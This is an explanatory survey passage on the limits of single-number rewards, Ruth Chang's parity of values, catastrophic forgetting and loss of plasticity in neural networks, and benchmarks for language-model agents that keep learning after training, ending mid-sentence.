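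John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that preferences meeting all the conditions except the last can be represented by a number for each history, its utility u, with gambles ranked by their average utility. One could then define the reward for a step as the change in utility that it brings, but that change might depend on everything that had happened before. The temporal condition removes this dependence. For a step t followed by a history h,

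u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

The reward r(t) now depends only on the latest step, so it is a Markov reward, the usual kind in reinforcement learning. The discount γ(t) can vary from step to step, whereas most designers choose a constant discount.

Bowling and colleagues also give an efficient procedure for turning suitable preferences into a reward, and they have formalised the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The result applies to an agent's own preferences as well as a designer's, whether a person chose those preferences or evolution produced them. It therefore neither supports nor undermines the origin claim.

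### Goals that a reward cannot express

Some simple goals don't meet the conditions. Suppose a robot walks to a shop and back, and can go through the park or along the river each way. Its owner wants it to take a different route each way, and doesn't mind which comes first. The reward can depend on whether the robot is going out or coming back and on its current route, but not on anything earlier.

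Let the rewards be a for going out through the park, b for going out by the river, c for coming back through the park and d for coming back by the river. The two trips the owner likes earn a + d and b + c. The two that the owner dislikes earn a + c and b + d. But

(a + d) + (b + c) = (a + c) + (b + d)

so the good trips can't both beat the bad ones, whatever the numbers. Discounting doesn't help, since it multiplies c and d by the same factor.

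Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved the general result in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) with a two-state example of this form. They also mention a grid in which an agent may go in any direction as long as it always goes in the same one. When they drew tasks at random in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, nearly every setting they tried included tasks that no Markov reward could express. The share of such tasks was larger when the acceptable behaviours differed more from one another.

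The robot's task breaks the temporal condition, which allows a shared earlier step to shrink a preference but never to reverse it. The river is the better way back if the robot went out through the park, but the worse way if it went out by the river. Letting the reward also depend on the route out fixes this by turning the task into an ordinary one, but a person or process must identify that the route out matters.

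Abel and colleagues give an efficient test for whether a suitable reward exists in a known environment. They also show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will face may therefore be unable to write the reward in advance, even with a clear goal.

Limits on harm are another awkward case. A firm might want as many deliveries as possible, provided that noise complaints average no more than two a day. Plan A brings 10 deliveries and 2 complaints. Plan B brings 30 deliveries and 3 complaints, so it breaks the limit and A is better. Plan C brings no deliveries and 1 complaint. A coin toss between A and C averages 5 deliveries and 1.5 complaints, while a coin toss between B and C averages 15 deliveries and 2 complaints. Both are within the limit, so the gamble containing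 B is better even though A is better than B, which violates independence.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object to single-number rewards more generally. They were replying to David Silver, Sutton and two co-authors, who had argued that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence. One example in the reply is a goal with a strict priority, such as always putting safety before speed. This goal breaks continuity, because a slow, safe journey is better than any gamble with even a tiny chance of an accident.

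They also point out that weighted sums miss some compromises. If one taxi ride scores 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 and 4, no choice of weights makes the third the winner. A passenger who judges a ride by its weaker score would still choose it. A designer could handle this case by using the lower score as the reward, so the problem is with weighted sums, not with using a single number.

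Vamplew and colleagues prefer to give the agent several rewards and keep them separate. The agent can then learn in advance how to act under different priorities, and switch quickly when the priorities change. This would make it easier for people to revise the objective, but it wouldn't determine which priorities the agent should have.

### Hard choices

The philosopher Ruth Chang denies the completeness condition. In *Hard Choices* (2017), she asks the reader to compare lemon sorbet with apple pie, purely for how good they taste at that moment. Someone may find that neither tastes better. If the two tasted equally good, improving the pie with whipped cream would make it taste better than the sorbet. Yet the same person may still find that neither tastes better after the pie is improved. So the original pie and the sorbet can't have been equally good.

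Chang concludes that the two are "on a par", meaning they can be compared, but neither is better and they aren't equal. She thinks many choices between careers or places to live are like this. In an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she repeats that the three familiar relations (more, less and equal) suit lengths and weights but not values.

The obvious reply is that one dessert really is better and the person can't tell. Chang answers that people have authority over what tastes good to them, and that the improvement can be made large enough to exceed any margin of error. This doesn't quite rule out the reply, because comparing a pie with a better pie is much easier than comparing a pie with a sorbet, so an improvement that is obvious in the first comparison could go unnoticed in the second. Other philosophers think there is no determinate fact about which option is better. Chang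 rejects that as well, because it would then be reasonable to settle a hard choice arbitrarily.

If she is right, no single utility can represent the person's tastes. One might try to save completeness by calling the desserts tied, but then the utilities would have to satisfy

u(pie) = u(sorbet) = u(pie with cream) > u(pie)

which is impossible. Calling parity a tie only moves the failure from completeness to transitivity. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, use Chang's work to make this kind of trouble for the reward hypothesis, though they present it as a point about incomparable values. *Hard Choices* argues that the options can be compared. Completeness fails either way, because it allows only better, worse and tied.

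Training on human feedback will produce a ranking even where the raters had none. If raters split evenly between two answers, the answers get equal predicted scores, and any slight improvement to one then makes it the predicted winner. Chang's argument implies that this prediction will sometimes be wrong.

A machine can still handle such cases by keeping several utilities and ranking one option above another only when all of them do. Suppose one utility gives sorbet 5, pie 3 and pie with cream 4, while another gives them 3, 4 and 5. Both rank pie with cream above plain pie, but the first puts sorbet above both pies and the second puts it below both. The program therefore ranks pie with cream above plain pie and leaves sorbet unranked against either, which matches what the person reported, though it can't distinguish parity from incomparability.

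Chang wants people to make the hard choices themselves. According to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, her team is developing tools that detect such choices inside an AI system and ask for human input, so that people can clarify their values and commit to them. This would be a limited version of the supervision claim, because people would judge only the cases where the options are on a par.

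On her view no option is better, so the reason for involving them has to be that the choice is theirs to make. That is persuasive for someone's career but less so for the order in which a robot stacks boxes. Her argument also complicates the standard claim, because even if everyone agreed that only human standards could settle comparisons, those standards would leave some comparisons unsettled.

### Learners that never stop

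A learner that never stops adapting might seem to need less from outside than one that trains once and stops. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines this kind of learning precisely enough to check. The definition starts with a set of fixed ways of behaving, such as those given by every possible setting of a neural network's parameters. A learning rule moves the agent from one member of the set to another as it gains experience. The agent has stopped learning if, from some point on, it always behaves like the same member. A problem counts as continual reinforcement learning if none of the best agents ever stops learning.

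The definition depends on a performance measure because it refers to the "best" agents. These are the agents that maximise v(λ, e), where λ is an agent, e is its environment, including the reward, and v summarises the rewards the agent will receive, commonly as a long-run average. Both the reward and v must be specified before anyone can ask whether a problem is continual.

The researchers illustrate this with ten small mazes that share the same squares but differ in their walls and rewards. At each step there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the maze will change without warning. They compared two versions of Q-learning, a method that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. One kept its step size fixed at 0.1 and the other gradually reduced it to zero. Averaged over 250 runs, the version with the fixed step size earned more reward because it kept adapting, a result the researchers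 call "unsurprising".

If v counted only the first 1,000 steps, the same mazes, rewards and agents would no longer make a continual problem. An agent that stopped learning at step 1,001 would score as well as one that continued, so at least one of the best agents would stop learning. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) treats the definition's performance measure as one possible choice, the risk-neutral one. A designer who cared more about disastrous runs than about the average could choose a different measure.

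The starting set of behaviours matters too, because an agent can count as a continual learner relative to one set but not another. Abel and colleagues reply that the choice isn't arbitrary in practice, since the available hardware and network design narrow it down. That seems fair, and the choice is more about how to describe learning than about what is worth learning.

The definition doesn't specify where the reward comes from. It could come from the environment or from a function inside the agent, and the mathematics would be the same. So a continual learner needs a measure of success, but the definition doesn't require a person to supply it.

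In practice, it is usually people who change an agent's goals. *Position* lists changing goals among the reasons a deployed agent should keep learning, and adds that designers or other stakeholders often impose the changes. In the mazes, the reward changed whenever the maze did. The programmers had written these changes into the environment, and the agent adapted to each new reward but did not revise its own objective.

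If an agent did rewrite its own reward, judging whether the new reward is better would require some measure other than the old and new rewards. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan want the field to study learners that keep improving without ever reaching a solution, and they list how to measure such a learner's progress as an open question.

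## Laboratory experiments on networks that learn from a changing stream

A system that learns continually needs both a measure of success and a network that can keep learning, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee such a network. Neural networks trained on a changing stream of data tend to fail in two ways. Training on something new can abruptly erase earlier abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Over a much longer period, a network can also lose the ability to learn anything new, which they call loss of plasticity.

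### Why new training overwrites old abilities

Gradient descent changes a network's parameters to lower the loss on the current data, and that loss does not measure performance on earlier tasks. For example, suppose a model computes θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and both parameters start at zero. In task A, the input (1, 0) should give 1. Training raises θ₁ to 1 and leaves θ₂ at zero, because θ₂ does not affect the output for this input.

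In task B, the input (1, 1) should give 3. Both parameters now affect the error equally, so gradient descent raises them by the same amount until they add up to 3, at θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = 1. That solves task B, but the model now answers task A with 2 instead of 1. The values θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 2 would have solved both tasks, but task B's gradient does not lead to them.

The same thing happens in networks with millions of parameters. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) reports that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the damage would be mild, because many small changes might mostly cancel out. Experiments in 1989 and 1990 showed that they don't. A network that forgets one task while learning another can often learn both if the examples are mixed together, so the forgetting isn't simply due to a lack of capacity.

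### Replay, penalties and separate parts

The most widely used remedy is replay. The system stores some old examples in a memory buffer and trains on them alongside the new ones, minimising

ℓ_total = ℓ_current + ℓ_replay

In the two-parameter model, storing task A's single example is enough for training to reach θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 2. Large networks need more examples, but van de Ven and colleagues note that a fairly small number can be enough, since keeping an ability usually takes less training than acquiring it. Some systems train a second model to generate imitations of the old data, though this works poorly when the data are complex. Which examples to store is an open question.

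A second remedy stores no examples and instead penalises changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. After learning task A, the network learns task B by minimising

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

L_B is the ordinary loss on task B. θ*_A,ᵢ is the value of parameter i at the end of task A, so the squared term grows as the parameter moves away from that value. Fᵢ, taken from a statistical quantity called the Fisher information, estimates how much moving the parameter would hurt performance on task A. λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that is stiffer for more important parameters.

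In the two-parameter model, F is 1 for θ₁ and 0 for θ₂. The penalty holds θ₁ at 1 and lets θ₂ rise to 2, which solves both tasks. If the penalty constrained both parameters equally, with λ and both values of F set to 1, the model would answer task A with about 1.67 and task B with about 2.33, and both answers would be wrong.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern in a larger network that learned to read handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled differently for each task. With equal penalties on changes to all weights, the network couldn't learn the second task properly, while elastic weight consolidation let it learn many tasks in a row with only a modest rise in errors. They also trained agents on sets of ten Atari video games, scoring each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better. The total stayed below 1 out of 10 with ordinary training, but agents trained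 with elastic weight consolidation learned several games. These agents also had replay buffers and a few parameters reserved for each game, so the result wasn't due to the penalty alone. In a replication on digit tasks, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) also found that the method greatly reduced forgetting but made new learning slightly worse.

The penalty protects an old answer whether or not it is worth keeping. Suppose new data show that the input (1, 0) should give 3 after all. If the old answer was a mistake, forgetting it would be an improvement, but the penalty keeps the model from reaching 3. The model settles on 2 with λ at 1, and on 1.5 with λ at 3. Kirkpatrick and colleagues chose λ for the Atari games by trying different values.

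A third approach gives each task a separate output layer, a different subset of active units or an entirely separate network. In the small model, one could freeze θ₁ after task A and train only θ₂. Separate networks can't overwrite one another, but they can't share what they learn either. Something also has to identify the current task so that the system uses the right part.

### Three test settings

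How badly a network forgets depends partly on the question it has to answer. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three standard settings. A network might, for example, train first on pictures of cats and chickens, and later on pictures of dogs and ducks.

| Setting | Question in the final test | Does the network know which pair the picture comes from? |
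|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | "Cat or chicken?" or "Dog or duck?" | Yes |
| Domain-incremental | "Mammal or bird?" | No, and it needn't work it out |
| Class-incremental | "Cat, chicken, dog or duck?" | No, and it must work it out |

The supplement to *Three types of incremental learning* reports a direct comparison in which researchers split the ten handwritten digits into five pairs and fed them to a network in a stream that moved gradually from one pair to the next. They then measured the network's accuracy on all ten digits.

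| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 97% | 75% | 43% |
| Penalty on weight changes | 99% | 78% | 43% |
| Replay from 1,000 stored images | 99% | 96% | 94% |
| All data available at once | 100% | 99% | 98% |

The penalty here is synaptic intelligence, which is related to elastic weight consolidation but takes less computation. It made no difference in the class-incremental setting. A likely reason is that the network learns to tell 0 from 1 and later 2 from 3, but rarely has to tell 0 from 2. Protecting old weights doesn't train it to make that distinction, whereas replay does, because it mixes old digits with new ones.

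The untreated network scored 97 per cent in one column and 43 per cent in another, although the stream of images was the same in all three. Some of the gap arises because guessing would score 50 per cent in the first two settings and 10 per cent in the third. The experimenters decided what the network had to remember by choosing the question, and they also supplied the labels. For example, 0 and 2 belong to the same class in the domain-incremental test, because both are even, but to different classes in the class-incremental test.

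The order of the tasks matters too. *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (Mitchell, Alliegro and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which the performance of most existing methods fluctuated drastically when the schedule changed. The score is usually the average accuracy over all tasks, weighted equally. With two tasks, a network that learns nothing after the first and one that remembers only the second can therefore both score 50 per cent. Researchers often report forgetting and new learning separately for this reason, but someone still has to choose between the two networks, and a hospital might choose differently from a news site.

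### When a network stops learning

Even a network that remembered everything would have a problem if it could no longer learn. Signs of this problem appeared in psychology experiments around 2000, but *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) tested it on a much larger scale.

Their main test used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They made a long series of tasks from 1,000 classes, and in each task the network had to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses. For each pair, the network went through 1,200 training images 250 times and then classified 200 new ones. The score covered only the current pair, so forgetting earlier pairs couldn't lower it. The pairs didn't get harder either, so a falling score meant the network was getting worse at learning.

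The networks reached up to 88 per cent accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network (one with no hidden layers). *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), the team's earlier account, reports a fall from 89 to 77 per cent. Changing the size of the training steps altered when the decline began but didn't prevent it.

A second experiment used CIFAR-100, another set of labelled pictures, and added five classes at a time until there were 100. The network kept training on the old classes, so this was again a test of learning rather than memory. Up to about 40 classes, it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes, presumably because earlier learning helped. By 100 classes, its accuracy was 5 per cent lower than that of a network trained from scratch.

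The third test used reinforcement learning to teach a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk. The friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, so the ant had to relearn its gait. The learning algorithm was PPO, which OpenAI also used for its Dota agent. It did well until the friction first changed, then got steadily worse. Even with constant friction, performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. Researchers usually stop such experiments at 3 million steps, which may be why the collapse had attracted little attention.

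Dohare and colleagues found three changes inside the failing networks. Many hidden units, which perform calculations between input and output, had stopped responding to any input. Such a unit receives no gradient, so training can't make it respond again. The weights had also grown large, which tends to slow learning, and many of the remaining units had become redundant. A new network has small, random and varied weights, and long training seems to use up that variety. Several popular techniques made the problem worse, including Adam, a standard method for adjusting step sizes.

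### Continual backpropagation

The team's remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps putting some of the original randomness back. At each update it does the following:

1. It adjusts all the weights by gradient descent, as in ordinary training.
2. It updates a usefulness score u for every hidden unit, u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|, where h is the unit's output and the w are its outgoing weights. A unit that contributes little to the next layer gets a low score.
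3. When a replacement is due, it picks the lowest-scoring unit among those that have existed for a minimum number of updates. Without this minimum, it would keep replacing new units, since they start with a score of zero.
4. It gives that unit new random incoming weights and sets the outgoing ones to zero, so the new unit affects nothing until training gives it a role.

The method rarely replaces units. In the CIFAR-100 network, it replaced about one of the 512 units in the last layer every 200 updates, which was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity. After 5,000 tasks on the ImageNet pairs, the network was still learning well. It reached its best accuracy on the last task after 10 passes through the data, compared with about 125 for a new network. The ant also kept walking when the method was combined with L2 regularisation, a small penalty on large weights.

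Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent isn't enough and that lasting learning needs a random component. That conclusion is reasonable for their experiments as a whole but doesn't hold for every one. The penalty on large weights involves no randomness, yet it let the network keep improving over 5,000 tasks on the ImageNet pairs. It did less well on scrambled digits and in one of the walking tests.

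The usefulness score automates a small judgement about what to keep, but it is calculated only from current data. A unit that supports a skill the network hasn't needed for months may therefore score low and be replaced. Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't tackle forgetting, and suggest a longer-term score as one possible solution.

### Work since 2024

*AltNet* (2025), which proposes another remedy for reinforcement learning, says that the precise cause of plasticity loss is unknown and that this makes it hard to tell directly whether a network has lost plasticity. *FIRE* (2026) lists several suspected signs, including inactive units and growing weights, and adds that the problem also harms performance on unseen data.

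*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested whether larger networks avoid losing their ability to learn. The researchers trained language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on a series of languages and checked how well they could still learn Vietnamese. Larger models took longer to lose this ability, but the delay grew more slowly than model size. The researchers infer that size alone probably won't prevent the problem, though this is an extrapolation, since the largest commercial models are far bigger than any they tested.

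*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) criticises the abrupt switches between tasks in earlier experiments as unnatural, and finds that the problem is less serious when the world changes gradually. The criticism is fair for the ImageNet pairs, where telling cats from houses can be followed immediately by telling stop signs from school buses. But abrupt switches can't be the whole explanation, because the ant's performance collapsed even on a floor that never changed, and the language models lost plasticity even with a constant mixture of languages.

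Continued training looks more promising for a system that needs only occasional updates. *Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025) reports that it can match the accuracy of retraining from scratch in about half the time. One technique is a penalty that pulls the weights back towards their random starting values. The researchers tested this on a network that learned 70 classes of picture and then 30 more, a much easier test than thousands of tasks in a row.

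### A world too big to learn once

In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton argued that the world will never be simple enough for a network to learn it once and stop. Their "big world hypothesis", as *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) explains it, is that the world is always more complex than the agent. An agent may therefore lack the capacity to store the best fixed solution and should keep adjusting an approximate one, which requires plasticity.

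Suppose a learner can store only one number, which it uses to predict the temperature in a place that is 20 degrees for half the year and 0 for the other half. The best fixed prediction is 10, which is wrong by 10 degrees every day. A learner that keeps moving its number towards recent temperatures is badly wrong only around the change of season. The pattern is the same every year, so a larger learner with a calendar could learn it once, but the small one has to keep learning because it can store only one number.

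Experimenters usually create this situation by giving the learner too little capacity for the task. *The World Is Bigger!* proposes making the agent part of the simulated world instead, so that the world necessarily exceeds it. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, also criticise existing test environments for changing unnaturally and fitting the hypothesis poorly. They describe a good agent as one that takes in, keeps and discards the "right information". A small agent can't keep everything, so it needs a standard for what is right. The hypothesis gives a reason for learning never to stop, but it also makes the choice of objective more important, because capacity used for one thing is unavailable for another.

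In July 2026, Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, the games programmer John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab in Toronto. They aim to build an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain, according to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* (2026). The agent should learn from experience rather than from large data sets, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (2026). Sutton thinks this requires new foundations. He calls current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*.

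The founders also want the agent to have a trillion parameters. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. This is best taken as a prediction, since the 2024 paper he co-wrote left forgetting to future work. Sequoia is not a neutral host, because it has invested in the company, as Nichols (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton's Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital*.

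Sutton outlined a design called OaK in a 2025 talk. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes it as a reinforcement learning agent in which every component learns continually. Each weight has its own step size, which the agent learns, and the agent keeps building new abstractions. The agent would therefore adjust many settings that engineers now adjust by hand, but it would still need a reward, as any reinforcement learning agent does.

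### The criticism of incremental classification

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the field has focused too much on one kind of test, in which a network learns to sort pictures into a growing set of classes. They think methods that do well on this test may fail elsewhere. An earlier paper, *Is Class-Incremental Enough for Continual Learning?* (2021), objected to the usual rule that old classes never reappear, which makes forgetting more severe than it would be in most real settings.

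One of their examples is recognising facial expressions from 12 muscle regions, each active or inactive. A replay method called iCaRL stores typical examples of each class, but 12 regions give 4,096 possible combinations, and 32 would give more than 4 billion. Most combinations would have no examples. Another example is a robot arm that must keep its hand on the surface of an imaginary sphere to avoid collisions. Elastic weight consolidation keeps important weights near their old values, which may preserve most of the skill, but a small change in the weights could still move the hand off the sphere and risk a collision.

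Another example is a robot pushing a box whose contents shift, so that its balance point can be anywhere. This work doesn't divide into separate tasks with clear boundaries. If the robot learned a poor way of pushing some boxes because it had seen few of them, it ought to forget that and learn a better one. A score that counts every loss of old behaviour as a failure would penalise this improvement.

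Mitchell and colleagues reason from examples and don't test most of these predicted failures, so it is uncertain how often they would occur. Their point about forgetting doesn't depend on that. They recommend that networks also learn to model the data as a whole, which would make it easier to recognise unfamiliar situations and to generate old examples for replay. Researchers would again be the ones changing the objective.

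### The decisions that stay with people

The most practical benefit of these methods is that they could make retraining unnecessary by preserving a network's memory and plasticity. Companies often discard a network and train a new one on all the old and new data, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

Some methods partly automate the choice of what to keep. In replay, a program can choose the stored examples. Elastic weight consolidation estimates which weights matter, and continual backpropagation picks units to replace. People still make many of the other choices. For the ImageNet pairs, Dohare and colleagues tried a range of settings for each method and kept those with the highest average accuracy over 5,000 tasks. A deployed system can't go through its future data several times to find the best settings, so these results show what a learner can do when people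 tune it well with hindsight.

The experimenters made almost all the choices about data and tasks, including the classes, their order and when changes happened. In the ImageNet test, they also reset the output layer at each new task, which in effect signalled to the network that the task had changed. A program compared the network's answers with labels that people had already provided, so nobody had to judge each answer. The ant's reward was also calculated automatically, but researchers had written it as a sum of four terms, including a bonus for moving forward and a penalty for large movements. This reward stayed the same when the friction changed, although the ant had to find a new way to walk.

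## Benchmarks for language models and agents that learn after training

The networks in those experiments could store what they learned only in their weights. A language-model agent, which is a language model plus the software that lets it act, has four other places to store what it learns. An agent that handles a firm's accounts might learn, for example, that one supplier lists its prices in cents instead of dollars.

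| Where the lesson goes | How long it lasts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Context: the text the model is reading now | Until the conversation ends | The software cuts or summarises old text to make room |
| Stored memories: notes and records outside the model | From one job to the next | The agent doesn't find the note, or trusts it after the supplier switches to dollars |
| Surrounding software, often called the harness: the code that controls what the model reads and when it runs | Until someone changes the code | The new rule covers only the cases its writer foresaw |
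| Tools: programs the model can call, such as a price converter | Until someone removes the tool | The model doesn't recognise when to use it |
| Weights | Through every later conversation, with nothing to look up | Training damages other abilities, and nobody can delete the lesson as easily as a note |

Agents can forget even when their models' weights don't change. Hu, Long and Wang (2026) showed that old and new memories compete for the limited space in an agent's context, so a useful old note may never reach the model. In Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench*, agents received new tools, written skills and specialist helper agents in stages. Some got up to 34.7 per cent worse at tasks they had already solved.

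### Eight ways to update the same model

Most tests cover only one kind of update. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) compares eight methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model.

Two of the methods change only text. GEPA rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best on a small set of test questions. ACE builds a playbook of lessons by adding, keeping or dropping entries.

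Four methods train all the weights. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on correct answers. SDFT trains it to imitate another version of itself. GRPO, a form of online reinforcement learning, has the model answer each question eight times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. SDPO, as tested here, trains the model to prefer its high-scoring answers to its low-scoring ones. (The paper that Harrington and colleagues cite for SDPO is about self-distillation, but they describe a method that uses pairs of answers, so their results may not apply to the original.)

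The other two methods, Cartridges and In-place TTT, compress what the model reads into a small set of adjustable numbers.

### Self-distillation, test-time training and cartridges

SDFT is a form of self-distillation, which tries to limit forgetting by taking the training targets from the model itself. In the original method, the "teacher" is the same model with a worked example added to its input. The "student" sees only the question, and training moves its probabilities for the next word towards the teacher's. The loss is

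Σ p(w) × ln(p(w) / q(w))

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for word w and q(w) is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives "profit" 80 per cent and "income" 20 per cent, while the student gives each 50 per cent. The loss is 0.19, and it reaches zero when the student also gives 80 and 20. Ordinary training on the single answer "profit" would keep pushing that word towards 100 per cent, which changes the model more.

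Harrington and colleagues used the model from the end of the previous stage as the teacher. This pulls the student towards the earlier model's answers, so it can preserve outdated ones, as elastic weight consolidation can. The method requires someone to supply the examples but not to rate the student's outputs.

In test-time training, a model updates some of its weights while it processes its input. In-place TTT does this in a few of the model's layers, one chunk of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so a company report of 12,000 tokens would take about three chunks. Its loss is self-supervised, meaning that the text itself provides the target. The model discards the weight changes before it processes the next report, so it can adapt to a long document but doesn't retain what it learned. In this comparison, the researchers also trained the model briefly between stages, and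 those changes did carry over.

Cartridges leaves the model's weights frozen and trains a block of numbers that stands in for a long text. The model writes questions and answers about the text, 8,192 pairs per stage in this comparison. Gradient descent then adjusts the block until the model responds much as it would with the text in its input. The block takes up as much room as 2,048 tokens, however long the text is. In a test on company reports, it had to stand in for up to 37 million tokens, or about 18,000 for each token of space. The model's questions partly determine what the block captures from the text, within four kinds of prompt that people supplied.

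Other methods change only a small part of the model. Sparse memory fine-tuning, for instance, trains only a few memory slots. In their survey *Beyond Static Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) judge that adding separate modules for new tasks can nearly eliminate forgetting but weakens the transfer of skills between tasks. They call replay the most direct remedy, though it requires storing old data, which privacy rules may forbid.

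### Learning three unrelated tasks

Harrington and colleagues trained the model on 500 examples of using software tools, then on 500 financial questions, then on 500 biology questions. They measured forgetting with backward transfer, which is the final score on a task minus the score just after training on it, averaged over every task except the last. If a model drops from 60 to 50 on tool use and from 70 to 66 on finance, its backward transfer is (−10 − 4)/2 = −7. Forward transfer is the score just before training on a task minus the original model's score, averaged over every task except the first.

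GEPA raised the financial score by almost 40 per cent but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. ACE's score rose and fell at the same points, though less sharply. Only SDFT finished with all three scores at or above the original model's. The scores for Cartridges and In-place TTT stayed mostly flat or got worse.

Some of this forgetting may be due to differences in answer format. Financial answers had to appear in a box and biology answers between tags, and an answer in the wrong format scored zero. A prompt tuned for one format could therefore fail in the other even if the model's answers were still correct.

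Backward transfer also penalises useful forgetting, the problem that Mitchell and colleagues raised. In *To Retain or to Adapt?*, Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026) argue that the field's emphasis on keeping everything a model has learned rests on an unstated assumption and can slow adaptation in a changing world.

### Facts that change

A good learner should replace outdated facts and keep the rest. To test whether a model does this, Harrington and colleagues compared copies of Wikipedia from four dates between November 2025 and February 2026. In each of three stages, they trained the model on 500 facts that had changed, then tested it on 50 changed facts and 50 stable ones, such as where the writer Jibra'il Dallal died (Aleppo). Scores run from 0 to 1.

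They also ran a stock-market test. The model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Method | Changing facts | Share prices |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Changed facts: 0.18 in the first stage, 0.24 in the last. Stable facts: down from 0.32 to 0.26 | Got worse on later years |
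| ACE | Same pattern as GEPA, but smaller | Fitted past years better, failed on later ones |
| SFT | No gain and no harm in a cleaned-up retest | Near 50% |
| SDFT | Stable facts: down from 0.30 to 0.15. No gain and no harm in the retest | About 50% on past years, up to 62% on later ones |
| GRPO | Changed facts: up 1.6 points on average and 6.2 at best. About 0.22 at the end of the retest | Fell on both past and later years |
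| SDPO | Stable facts fell. Changed facts reached 0.22 in the retest, with little harm | Held up on later years |
| Cartridges | Changed facts: down 0.8 points on average | 55–58% on past and later years |
| In-place TTT | Within a few points of the original model | 34.5–51.5%, averaging 46.9% |

Among the methods that train the weights, GRPO handled changed facts best because it learned some of them without losing stable ones. GEPA scored higher on the changed facts but lost stable ones, which its selection process did not reward it for keeping.

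GRPO's lead of 6.2 points is small, however, amounting to about three of the 50 test facts. Many of the Wikipedia edits also only reformatted text or reordered lists, without adding new facts. For the retest, the researchers kept only kinds of fact with one clear answer, used a language model to discard edits that didn't change the meaning, and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. GRPO and SDPO then both finished at about 0.22, against 0.17 for the original model. GRPO's scores dipped in the middle of the retest, whereas in the first version it had done best in the middle stage.

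Most of the damage to stable facts also disappeared in the retest, so little evidence remains that self-distillation corrupts facts that haven't changed. Self-distillation still failed to teach the model the new facts.

### When the reward is noisy

GRPO did badly on share prices. A sensible reading of a promising report gets no reward if the whole market happens to fall that month, and GRPO then reinforces guesses of "down". In the Wikipedia test, the reward depended on a recorded answer, which is much less subject to luck.

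SDFT's 62 per cent could be the result of chance. By that stage at most one later year, with 50 reports, remained to be tested, so the score amounts to about 31 correct predictions, where guessing would give 25.

The table isn't a general ranking either, as Harrington and colleagues say. Each method that trained all the weights made only about 16 updates per stage, and SFT used smaller steps than the others because the model collapsed with larger ones. A bigger model might also behave differently.

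### Tasks that build on one another

Another test used working copies of web applications, including Gmail. An agent might have to create a label, rename it and then apply it to a particular email. A program checked the state of the application after each step, so the agent got no credit for merely claiming success.

Harrington and colleagues tried only two of the methods here. An ACE playbook raised Qwen3-32B's score on three-step tasks from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent. They held back no tasks for a separate test, so some of the gain may come from practice on the tested tasks. The smaller Qwen3-8B completed no multi-step tasks at first. After fine-tuning on successful runs by larger models, it completed 40 per cent of the three-step tasks but only 6.7 per cent of the ten-step ones.

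The agent's own actions only partly determined the order of these stages, although the researchers attribute the order to those actions. The actions determined the state in which the agent found the application at each step, but the researchers had generated the instructions beforehand.

### Measuring gain from experience

A high score on a series of tasks doesn't show that an agent learned from them, since it may have been good from the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore ran each system twice, once keeping its experience from task to task and once starting afresh every time. They calculate

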